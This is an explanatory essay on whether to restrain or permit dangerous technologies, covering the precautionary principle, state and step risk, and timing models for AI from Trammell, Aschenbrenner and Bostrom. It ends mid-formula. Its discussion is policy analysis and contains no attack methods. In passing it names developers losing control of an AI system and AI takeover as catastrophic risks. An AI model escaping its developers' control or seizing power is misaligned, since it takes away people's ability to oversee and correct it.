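# Suppressing or permitting dangerous technology: the trade-offs

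## The two errors: restraining too much and restraining too little

Suppression of a technology is deliberate restraint on developing or using it. Governments, funders, companies and scientists can impose it, by means ranging from warning notices to war. Permission means letting development go ahead with little or no deliberate restraint. Regulators of medicine, farming and energy have argued over the balance between the two for decades. The argument is more serious for nuclear technology, biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the worst outcome people fear from them is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future potential.

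Restraining a technology and permitting it can both be mistakes, and governments ran into trouble both ways with asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that authorities long disregarded the chance that asbestos damaged lungs because nobody had proved a causal link. It adds that by the time researchers had established one, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved to ban most asbestos products in 1989, a federal court objected that many of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer.

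### Strength, scope and duration

At the weak end of suppression, the state only requires disclosure. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to disclose exposure to carcinogens and reproductive toxins, but people can still buy and sell the products. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats this as precaution by disclosure in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Voluntary norms about what scientists publish and pauses in public funding are also fairly weak, since they leave the work legal.

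A stronger measure is to make developers pass a test before they can proceed, as drug regulators do when they require extensive trials before a medicine reaches the market. A moratorium goes further and stops an activity temporarily. The United Kingdom adopted one on genetically modified crops under pressure from consumers and environmental groups. The EPA's asbestos rule was a ban on manufacture, import, processing and distribution, though a court struck down most of it in 1991. Force goes further than a ban. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, stating as its reason that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the philosopher Daniel Steel uses the invasion to test what precaution can justify in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. For AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that aggressively seeks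 sole dominance.

Restraints vary in scope and duration as well as strength. A restraint may cover one product or a whole line of research, apply in one country or all of them, and last permanently or only until a test result comes back. A pause is a halt that its supporters mean to lift. A strict ban in one country may restrain the world's development of a technology less than a mild rule that every country keeps. Countries are also more cautious about some risks than others. Sunstein observes that Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef and genetically modified food, but less strict about mad cow disease and carcinogens in food additives.

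### How each error does harm

The best-known harm of suppressing a technology is the loss of its benefits. Regulators who require long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but also delay access to good ones. Economists call this delay the drug lag. Sunstein gives genetically modified "golden rice" as another example, since cheaper and healthier food might save many lives in poor countries. Both that benefit and the possible harms of genetically modified food are uncertain.

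Restraint can also prolong an existing danger. A country that gives up nuclear power is likely to burn more coal and gas, which warm the climate. Restraint could also leave the world at greater risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war, if the restrained technology could have helped prevent one.

A restriction may also move an activity elsewhere instead of stopping it. In 2001 the head of the EPA worried that a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water would force small water companies to close, and that their customers would dig private wells with worse water. Dangerous research can also move, to a laboratory abroad or a secret one at home, where the people in charge may be less careful.

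The last cost comes from enforcement. If a small group could build a devastating weapon with ordinary equipment, a ban would work only if someone watched nearly everybody. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* weighs the danger to political liberty, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that every state faced with such an invention would need machinery for "continuous surveillance and control of its citizens". That machinery could stay in place after it was no longer needed. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* recalls the philosopher Toby Ord's scenario of a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever resist. If such a regime lasted, humanity would lose its potential much as it would through extinction.

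Permitting dangerous technology does harm in more obvious ways. One is through accidents, as when a laboratory leaks a pathogen or developers lose control of an AI system. Another is misuse. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop or acquire weapons that could kill nearly everyone, but it lacked the means. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that widely available AI with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would make those means easier to obtain. They also fear destructive competition, in which a shift in the balance of power makes war between great powers more likely.

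A slower harm is entrenchment, where whoever gets a powerful technology first uses it to stay dominant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists mechanisms that concentrate power or lock in values among the grand challenges of rapid AI progress, alongside AI takeover and highly destructive technologies. Lasting tyranny could therefore result from either error. A state may become tyrannical to enforce a ban, or a company or government may do so because nobody restrained it.

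### Hazard rates, state risk and step risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If the cumulative risk is H, the chance of survival is e^(−H) and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A steady hazard of 0.2% a year adds up to H = 0.2 over a century, which gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe. Over five centuries, H reaches 1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 63%.

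Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that, under this formula, a hazard rate that stays above some fixed positive level, however low, eventually makes catastrophe certain, because H grows without limit. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if H stays finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. If the 0.2% hazard halved every fifty years, H would never exceed about 0.14, and the chance of catastrophe over all future time would be about 13%, less than the chance in a single century at the steady rate.

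Dangers also differ in whether they grow with time. A state risk builds up the longer people stay in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example, since without any means of deflecting them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and moving slowly does not in general change its size. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on a site about effective altruism, credits the distinction to Bostrom and concludes that state risks are a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Step risks give no general reason to hurry or delay, because the right pace depends on whether people can use the extra time to make the step safer.

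Many real dangers come partly from a single step and partly from the situation that follows it. Building the first nuclear weapons was such a step, but the arsenals still exist, and the danger from them grows each year. Somebody who thinks AI will resemble nuclear weapons in this respect will expect the danger to continue after the step is over.

### When waiting pays

When a new technology carries a step risk that safety research is reducing, and success would end the existing state risk, society has to decide how long to wait before taking the step. People who study the timing of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) have a simple rule that fits any technology with this structure. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the step risk by more than the state risk during that year.

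Suppose the background risk of catastrophe is 0.2% a year and taking the step today carries a 5% risk. Safety work reduces the step risk continuously at 10% a year, so it is 5% × e^(−0.1t) after t years. Never taking the step leaves about an 18% chance of catastrophe over a century, and more after that. The first year of delay cuts the step risk by almost 0.5 percentage points and adds only 0.2 points of background risk. The tenth year cuts the step risk by only 0.19 points, which is less than the background risk it adds, so waiting that extra year increases the total risk.

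To find the best date exactly, write r for the background hazard rate, g for the rate at which the step risk falls, and p₀ for the step risk today. The chance of coming through safely after waiting t years is the chance of surviving the wait times the chance of surviving the step:

S(t) = e^(−rt) × (1 − p₀e^(−gt))

Write p for the step risk at time t. Setting the derivative of S to zero gives g·p = r·(1 − p): the rate at which waiting removes step risk equals the background hazard, with a small correction because a step that would fail anyway loses nothing by coming later. Solving for p gives the step risk at which to go, and the waiting time follows:

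p* = r / (r + g)

t* = (1/g) × ln(p₀ / p*)

Here p* is 0.002 / 0.102, or just under 2%, and t* is about 9.4 years. The total risk from the wait and the step is about 3.8%. If the step risk today is below p*, it is best not to wait.

The answer moves a good deal when the inputs do. Each row below changes one number in the example and keeps the others.

| Case | Best wait | Step risk on going | Total risk |
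|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 9.4 years | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Step risk falls 5% a year | 5.2 years | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Step risk falls 2% a year | none | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Background risk 0.1% a year | 16.2 years | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Background risk 0.5% a year | 0.5 years | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Background risk 1% a year | none | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Step risk today 20% | 23.2 years | 2.0% | 6.4% |

Slower safety work shortens the best wait here because each year of delay reduces the step risk by less. Waiting is not worthwhile if the step risk falls by less than about 3.8% a year or if the background risk exceeds about 0.53% a year. In the extreme case, a pause in which nobody does any safety work has drawbacks and no benefit. The last row shows that a more dangerous technology calls for a longer wait, but p*, the level of step risk at which to go ahead, stays the same, since it depends only on the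 background risk and the speed of safety work.

The best length of wait therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the world already is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural hazards threaten humanity with extinction at a rate below one in 870,000 a year. If that were the only background risk, the best wait in the example would be about 84 years. Any argument for hurrying to improve humanity's chances of survival has to rest on man-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and estimates of those vary widely. Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on his book *Superintelligence*.

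The model considers only the chance that humanity survives, so it ignores the people who die during the wait from causes that the new technology might have cured. It also assumes that success removes the whole background risk. If success would remove only half of that risk, then over any fixed period only that half is a reason not to wait, and the best wait in the example rises to about 16 years.

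A more serious problem is that the model assumes a single decision-maker picks the date. A government that fears for its own survival may face a much higher background risk than humanity does. If that risk is 1% a year, the government would accept a step risk of up to about 9%, whereas humanity as a whole should wait until the step risk falls to 2%. Safety research can even lead such a government to proceed sooner. If a new technique cut the step risk from 12% to 8%, the government would proceed immediately, although everyone else would gain from a longer wait.

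### The precautionary principle

The timing rule needs numbers, which are mostly guesses for a technology that nobody has built yet. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to decide without them. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and has spread through treaties and European law. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers, officials and activists drew up in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity.

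Sunstein accepts the mild version of the precautionary principle as common sense but objects to a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that the strong version gives no direction, because regulation also creates possible risks, through lost benefits and through substitutes. The principle therefore forbids regulating, doing nothing and everything in between. For example, ground-level ozone probably harms health, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts, so a strong precautionary principle would require both strict limits and no limits.

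Sunstein gives a psychological explanation for why so many people find the precautionary principle helpful. People feel losses relative to the status quo more keenly than forgone gains, trust nature more than new technology, and focus on whichever danger comes to mind most easily. Because they overlook the other risks, the principle seems to offer guidance.

One reply is that Sunstein criticizes a version of the precautionary principle that is easy to refute. Most formulations require a serious threat, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the historical cases the harms of acting and of not acting were seldom evenly balanced. Steel adds that the mild version has more content than Sunstein allows, because it rules out decision procedures that stall when evidence is uncertain. Officials have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

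A more ambitious reply narrows the principle to catastrophes. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version under which society should phase out or sharply restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism links it to a catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner ties the principle to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He applies it only when nobody can estimate the likelihoods, the alternatives could realistically lead to unacceptable outcomes, and people care little for gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. Sunstein has moved partway toward this position. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he defends special precautions against worst cases but warns that removing one worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

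Narrowing resolves the ozone example but helps less with technologies that might both cause and prevent a catastrophe. In the timing example, proceeding now and never proceeding could both end in extinction, so maximin cannot rank one above the other, and there is no safe minimum to fall back on. People who see little danger in standing still will think that Gardiner's conditions hold for superintelligence, while people who think the present world is dangerous, or who care a great deal about what the technology could do for them, will disagree.

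Steel instead applies the precautionary principle to the precautions themselves. Each version of the principle specifies how strong the evidence must be, and how grave the harm, to justify a given precaution. Steel's consistency requirement is that the version that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. A minimum standard of evidence doesn't ensure this by itself, because the evidence that the precaution would cause harm may also meet the standard. Among the precautions that remain, Steel's efficiency requirement favours those with smaller drawbacks. On Steel's view, if no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war in some situation, the principle cannot justify that war.

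This test is a serious challenge to drastic forms of suppression. Somebody who wants to ban a technology because it could plausibly destroy humanity must ask whether the ban, or the surveillance or war needed to enforce it, could plausibly do the same. The test is less helpful for choosing between measures that both pass or both fail. In the timing example, a rule against any avoidable course with more than a 4% risk of extinction would exclude going now and never going, but allow a wait of about nine years. But applying that rule requires probabilities, which the precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

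### The views on how much to restrain

The main views differ on how large the dangers on each side are, whose interests count, and what restraint can achieve. Those who favour continuing argue that standing still is dangerous too, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero. Those who favour moving soon give weight to people now alive, many of whom will die if life-saving technology comes late, and Bostrom has built models of timing around them. Supporters of prohibition hold that some lines of research are so dangerous that nobody should pursue them. Others would police the use of dangerous technology, and have to explain how the police would not become the greater danger. Advocates of differential technological development want to slow dangerous inventions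 and speed up protective ones so that protection comes first. Those who would control the pace accept that the technology is coming, but want it to arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

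## The case for continuing: standing still is dangerous too

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute the usual assumption that slowing technology would make human survival more likely. If existing technology can already destroy civilisation, a society that stays at the present level faces some risk every year, for as long as it stays there. They conclude that even people who care only about survival should often welcome technological progress, despite its short-term hazards.

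### Speed and exposure

The simplest version of the argument covers only state risk, the danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. Let A stand for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

The same total can be added up over levels of technology instead of years. If technology advances at speed s, crossing a small range of levels dA takes dA/s years. The risk from that range is the hazard rate multiplied by those years, so

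X = ∫ (δ(A) / s) dA

As long as technology keeps advancing without limit, it passes through every level once, whatever the speed. Speed affects the risk only by changing how long technology spends at each level, so going faster through any range of levels reduces the risk from that range and leaves the rest unchanged. Similarly, a driver who has to travel the whole length of a road below a crumbling cliff spends less time under the falling rocks by driving faster.

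Suppose three stages of technology lie ahead, each lasting fifty years at the present speed. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first stage, 0.4% in the second, 0.1% in the third, and negligible after that.

| Course | Cumulative risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 0.30 | 26% |
| Twice the speed throughout | 0.15 | 14% |
| Twice the speed in the first stage only | 0.275 | 24% |
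| Permanent halt in the first stage | no limit | certain in the end |

Doubling the speed in the first stage alone brings the dangerous second stage 25 years closer. People alive at the time would see the hazard rate quadruple sooner and might well blame the acceleration, even though it lowered the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth" in slides from January 2025.

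The permanent halt is the safest course for a long time. After a century it has run about a 10% risk of catastrophe, against 22% for a world that continued at the present speed. Its total risk becomes the higher of the two only after 300 years, because by then the other world has long been out of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down, but their claim is about the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

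Society also has to keep the progress it gains from the speed-up. If it adopts riskier technology for a decade and then returns to the old path, it adds risk and saves no time.

If the hazard rate does not fall fast enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration then makes no difference to the chance of lasting survival, but a permanent one can. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A. If A grows as 1 + t, X is infinite and the chance of lasting survival is zero. If a permanent acceleration makes A grow as (1 + t)² instead, X is 1 and the chance is 37%. Under these assumptions, faster progress along a fixed path either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

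### Permanent stagnation

A permanent halt fixes the hazard rate at its level when progress stopped, so catastrophe is eventually certain, however low the rate. Returning to a safer age would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to repeat the past century's nuclear stand-offs and dirty industrialisation. If the world were sent back enough times, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

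How much this matters in practice depends on δ, the annual risk of catastrophe. If δ is 0.1%, the average wait is 1,000 years, and if it is 0.001%, the average wait is 100,000 years. Someone who thinks the present world is nearly safe can accept the mathematics and still not be very worried.

Another objection, from Bostrom, is that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died of it. A civilisation that stopped for good at roughly today's technology might have a long and fairly comfortable history, but it would never come close to what it could have achieved, and most of the people a more advanced civilisation could have supported would never live. Bostrom therefore sees stagnation as the same kind of loss as extinction, which also closes off nearly everything humanity might have become.

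Unlike Bostrom, Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only extinction and similarly complete losses of human welfare as catastrophes. In their model, stagnation is dangerous because something eventually destroys the stagnant world. If the present hazard rate is tiny, their argument loses most of its practical force, but Bostrom's is unaffected. Bostrom's argument, however, depends on how much one values the lives and achievements that a halt would prevent, and it applies only if the halt is irreversible.

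### How wealth could buy safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government, or "planner", that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Technology A now also sets the most that society could consume. The planner lets people consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on things like pandemic detection or by forbidding risky ways of producing goods. Consumption C and the hazard rate are then

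C = A × x

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how fast technology raises the danger and β how strongly sacrifice reduces it. For a given x, more advanced technology is always more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this on purpose, so that any later fall in risk has to come from policy.

They also assume that β is larger than α. Since x = C/A, the hazard rate equals k × C^β / A^(β−α). If consumption stays fixed while technology advances, and all the extra output goes to safety, the hazard rate falls. If β were no larger than α, holding consumption fixed would not lower the hazard rate, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

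A third number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The planner sacrifices nothing as long as a little more safety is worth less than the consumption it costs. Once safety is worth buying, the best policy keeps the two equal at the margin, which gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × V)

where V is the value the planner puts on civilisation's future. When γ is greater than 1, V approaches a ceiling while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, so the hazard rate falls as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, the hazard rate eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. In plainer terms, a rich society gains little from another increase in income and has a great deal to lose by dying.

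As a result, the hazard rate rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve. *Securing posterity*, a Works in Progress essay that presents Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the argument to general readers, compares it to the theory that pollution first grows with the economy and later declines. The planner need not care much about distant generations for this to happen. In the main simulation, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year, and technology also grows by 2% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start the simulation in 1949, when war between nuclear superpowers first became possible, and set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. The rate rises for roughly another 25 years, peaks below 0.2% and then declines. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. In the simulation, the chance of surviving from today onward is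 about 65%.

A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a large benefit if the whole future is at stake, but small next to many estimates of the danger from a single technology. If the leap itself carried a risk of slightly more than 1%, it would cancel the benefit.

A longer acceleration also helps before the faster growth arrives. People who expect that growth have a more valuable future to protect, so the planner accepts less risk. Growth that is too slow can be as bad as none. With the numbers used in the simulation, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, so adding the same amount of technology every year would not be enough.

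Much depends on γ, for which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take a central estimate of 1.5 from macroeconomics. If γ were 1 or less, the planner would keep accepting risk for extra consumption, so the hazard rate would not fall fast enough and catastrophe would be certain. When γ is below 1, acceleration can even shorten civilisation's life expectancy by moving it sooner from a primitive but fairly safe state to a richer, more dangerous one.

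### When progress itself is the danger

The models above leave out step risk, the danger of moving to a new level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add it by making the hazard rate proportional to s^ζ, where s is the speed of progress. Dividing by s, as before, gives the risk from each level of technology, which is proportional to s^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers this risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

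If ζ is exactly 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. If the future holds a hundred hazardous experiments and each carries a 0.1% risk, the total risk is about 9.5% whether scientists carry them out over ten years or a hundred. The economist Charles Jones made this assumption in what he called a "Russian roulette" model of technology. Speed lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, because the hazard rate then rises more than in proportion to speed. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate and halves the time, so the total risk doubles. ζ could exceed 1 if developers in a hurry skipped tests, or if new dangers arrived faster than anyone could learn to handle them.

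If step risk were the only danger, the safest course would be to stop, since nobody would carry out the later experiments. With both kinds of risk, the safest speed lies between stopping and going as fast as possible. Suppose the world has to cross a range of technology that would take a century at today's speed. Suppose also that the state hazard is 0.1% a year, and that the step hazard is 0.4% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of speed. If s is speed relative to today's, cumulative risk is 0.1/s + 0.4s.

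| Speed relative to today | State risk | Step risk | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 57% |

The safest speed here is half of today's. It would be zero only if there were no state risk, because any state risk grows without limit as speed approaches zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point in their December 2025 version, where they write that the risk-minimising growth rate may be finite but that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

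The safest rate of progress can be above zero and still be slow. In the example it is half today's rate, but it would be twice today's if the two hazards changed places. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the risk-minimising rate "may easily be high", and they point out that below it society faces no trade-off, since faster progress brings both more consumption and more safety. Someone who favours slowing down can accept all of this and hold that the world is already above that rate.

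Policy can make speed less harmful, because a good planner spends more on safety when faster progress increases the danger. With ordinary estimates of γ, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration can lower the total risk even when the hazard rises somewhat more than in proportion to speed, provided that safety efforts are already under way. But this result is more likely in their model because they assume that safety efforts cover every current experiment at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. They think policy probably would not have this effect in other plausible models.

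### The time of perils

The case for continuing is most attractive if the danger eventually passes. The astronomer Carl Sagan, the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord, and others have suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a single dangerous period that will end with humanity either destroying itself or becoming secure. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people mostly assert this without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, and they offer the policy model partly to provide that defence. Without the model, they write, people who accelerated progress to reduce risk would be acting on "blind hope".

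According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the rising and falling curve the best argument for the time of perils but does not find it convincing. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption drives the risk, but in reality the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. A society that cared more about safety and less about consumption might therefore do little to reduce those risks.

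Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the model in their later draft is robust to this criticism. They have a point, since the hazard rate in that model rises directly with technology. But the objection also applies to the model's assumption that β is larger than α, which means that a society can always make itself safer by putting its extra output into safety. The model does not show that this is true of engineered diseases or advanced AI. If a small group could build a devastating weapon with cheap equipment, a rich society might be unable to make itself safe without spending more than it could survive. Aschenbrenner allowed for something like this in 2020, writing that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

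Some evidence suggests that wealth makes societies safer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that standard economic models imply a growing preference for safety over growth and seem consistent with data. It is unclear how far this applies to extinction. Smog and dangerous workplaces harm people repeatedly and visibly, so voters can see what a law has achieved. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in that way, and a country that pays to prevent one gets only a small part of the benefit.

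Doubting the time of perils does not by itself justify slowing down. If the hazard rate stays high forever, catastrophe eventually comes at any speed of progress, so slowing down cannot improve the chance of lasting survival. Slower progress might still postpone the catastrophe, and a pessimist who values the centuries before it has good reason to want that.

Even people who expect the danger to pass may prefer to avoid its peak. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the argument, suggests that stagnation could be better if present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose the hazard today is 0.02% a year, and the route to permanent safety carries a cumulative risk of 0.4, or a 33% chance of catastrophe. A world that stood still would take 2,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Its cumulative risk would eventually be higher,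 but it would have 2,000 years to look for a safer route. Estimates of the danger over the coming century do not settle whether the real situation resembles this example, because much of that danger comes from technologies that do not exist yet and that a halt would prevent.

The same commenter points out that society could also flatten the curve by spending a larger share of its resources on safety while growing at the same speed. The commenter thinks most people worried about existential risk are trying to do this rather than stop growth.

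### Unequal speeds and bad policy

The result that faster progress cannot raise the total risk also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which this fails. Let the hazard rate be technology multiplied by a second factor x, which in this example stands for policies and protective tools that improve with time and do not depend on how fast technology advances:

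δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2)

If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). The total hazard over all future time is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more.

| Growth of technology (k) | Cumulative risk | Chance of lasting survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standing still) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 or more | no limit | 0 |

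Accelerating technology from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 therefore reduces the chance of lasting survival from 14% to zero, because protection improves on the same schedule as before and the danger outpaces it.

Standing still is the safest course in this example, which contradicts the earlier result that stagnation makes catastrophe certain. That result assumed that the hazard rate stays constant when technology does. If governments could keep improving treaties, diplomacy and emergency planning during a halt, and these alone could bring the hazard rate close to zero, a stagnant world might survive. It is doubtful that they could, because many protections, such as vaccines and early detection of new diseases, are themselves technologies and would stop improving too.

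In the policy model x responds to the danger, so the counterexample no longer applies. But that model requires a competent planner who acts for the whole world. Real governments compete, and a country that restrains a dangerous technology may worry mainly about falling behind. When Aschenbrenner posted the first draft online, as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), a commenter quoted the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the draft treated risk policy as a single collective decision and left out rivalry. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise consider how the falling part of the curve might not occur, for example because of a lack of coordination.

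Present spending gives the critics some support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this figure is far too low for their purposes, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of efforts aimed mainly at smaller disasters. But they also cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy is far from optimal even for governments that discount the future at ordinary rates.

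Slowing down is not automatically safer when policy is bad. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich and cautious sooner. A government that underspends on safety for another thirty years and then catches up might not meet that standard, but permanent rivalry between great powers might, particularly if each used every gain in technology to build more dangerous weapons.

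### One exceptionally dangerous technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern overall technological progress and apply less to whether to restrain a particular technology. They note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They would judge a restraint by how precisely it targets the danger and how little it slows progress in general.

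Restraining one technology seldom stops progress elsewhere. The essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives the example of nuclear power, where regulation probably slowed American economic growth over the following 45 years, but other industries kept growing and innovating. Critics who predict that a long halt to AI would lead to stagnation or collapse therefore need a further reason to think AI is different.

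AI can speed up research in nearly every other field, including medicine and defences against disease, so halting AI would slow general progress more than halting nuclear power did. The more protective technology people expect from AI, the more a ban would resemble the general slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against.

Even so, a temporary halt can be worthwhile on their own assumptions. If a ten-year pause in AI somehow froze all technology at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, it would add about a 1% risk of catastrophe. In the earlier timing example, ten years of safety research would cut the step risk from 5% to under 2%, so the pause would remove far more risk than it added. If safety research reduced the step risk by only 1% a year, the risk would still be 4.5% after ten years, and the pause would add more risk than it removed.

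Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same reasoning to AI laboratories. Merely stretching the same advance over more months adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. But safety research during the extra months can make every later model less hazardous, and Gan says nobody knows how productive that research would be.

The case for continuing does not support leaving dangerous technology unregulated. In the policy model, progress lowers the risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasize this against the investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay that shares their view that stagnation is dangerous, argues that progress carries risks too, and that which is worse can vary from case to case.

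## The case for moving soon: the lives of people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. If a new technology could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it would let people die whom it could have saved, even if the delay made humanity's survival more likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a series of models on this idea to ask when people now alive should want superintelligence to be launched. He expects that, if it goes well, superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

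The models use a person-affecting view, which considers the effects of a launch on people who already exist but not on people who might be born later. Bostrom treats this as only part of a fuller ethical view. In 2003 he argued that, for the sake of future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom prefers to compare AI development to surgery, whereas its critics often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation is still in danger, unlike a roulette player who puts down the gun. The patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once or give them many more years of better health. Waiting makes sense if a more skilful surgeon may soon be available, but not if the patient is likely to die first.

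To put numbers on this, Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

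(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the annual risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
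| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom's 97% figure is the break-even risk if only average lifespan counts and the only alternative is to give up superintelligence for good. He does not present it as an acceptable risk. Hardly anyone faces that choice, since a society that declines to launch this year can launch later, when safety research may have made launching less dangerous. He also writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

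### How long to wait

Once waiting is possible, the problem has the same structure as the earlier timing example, with ordinary death in place of extinction. With g again the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is equivalent to launching when the risk has fallen to p*:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

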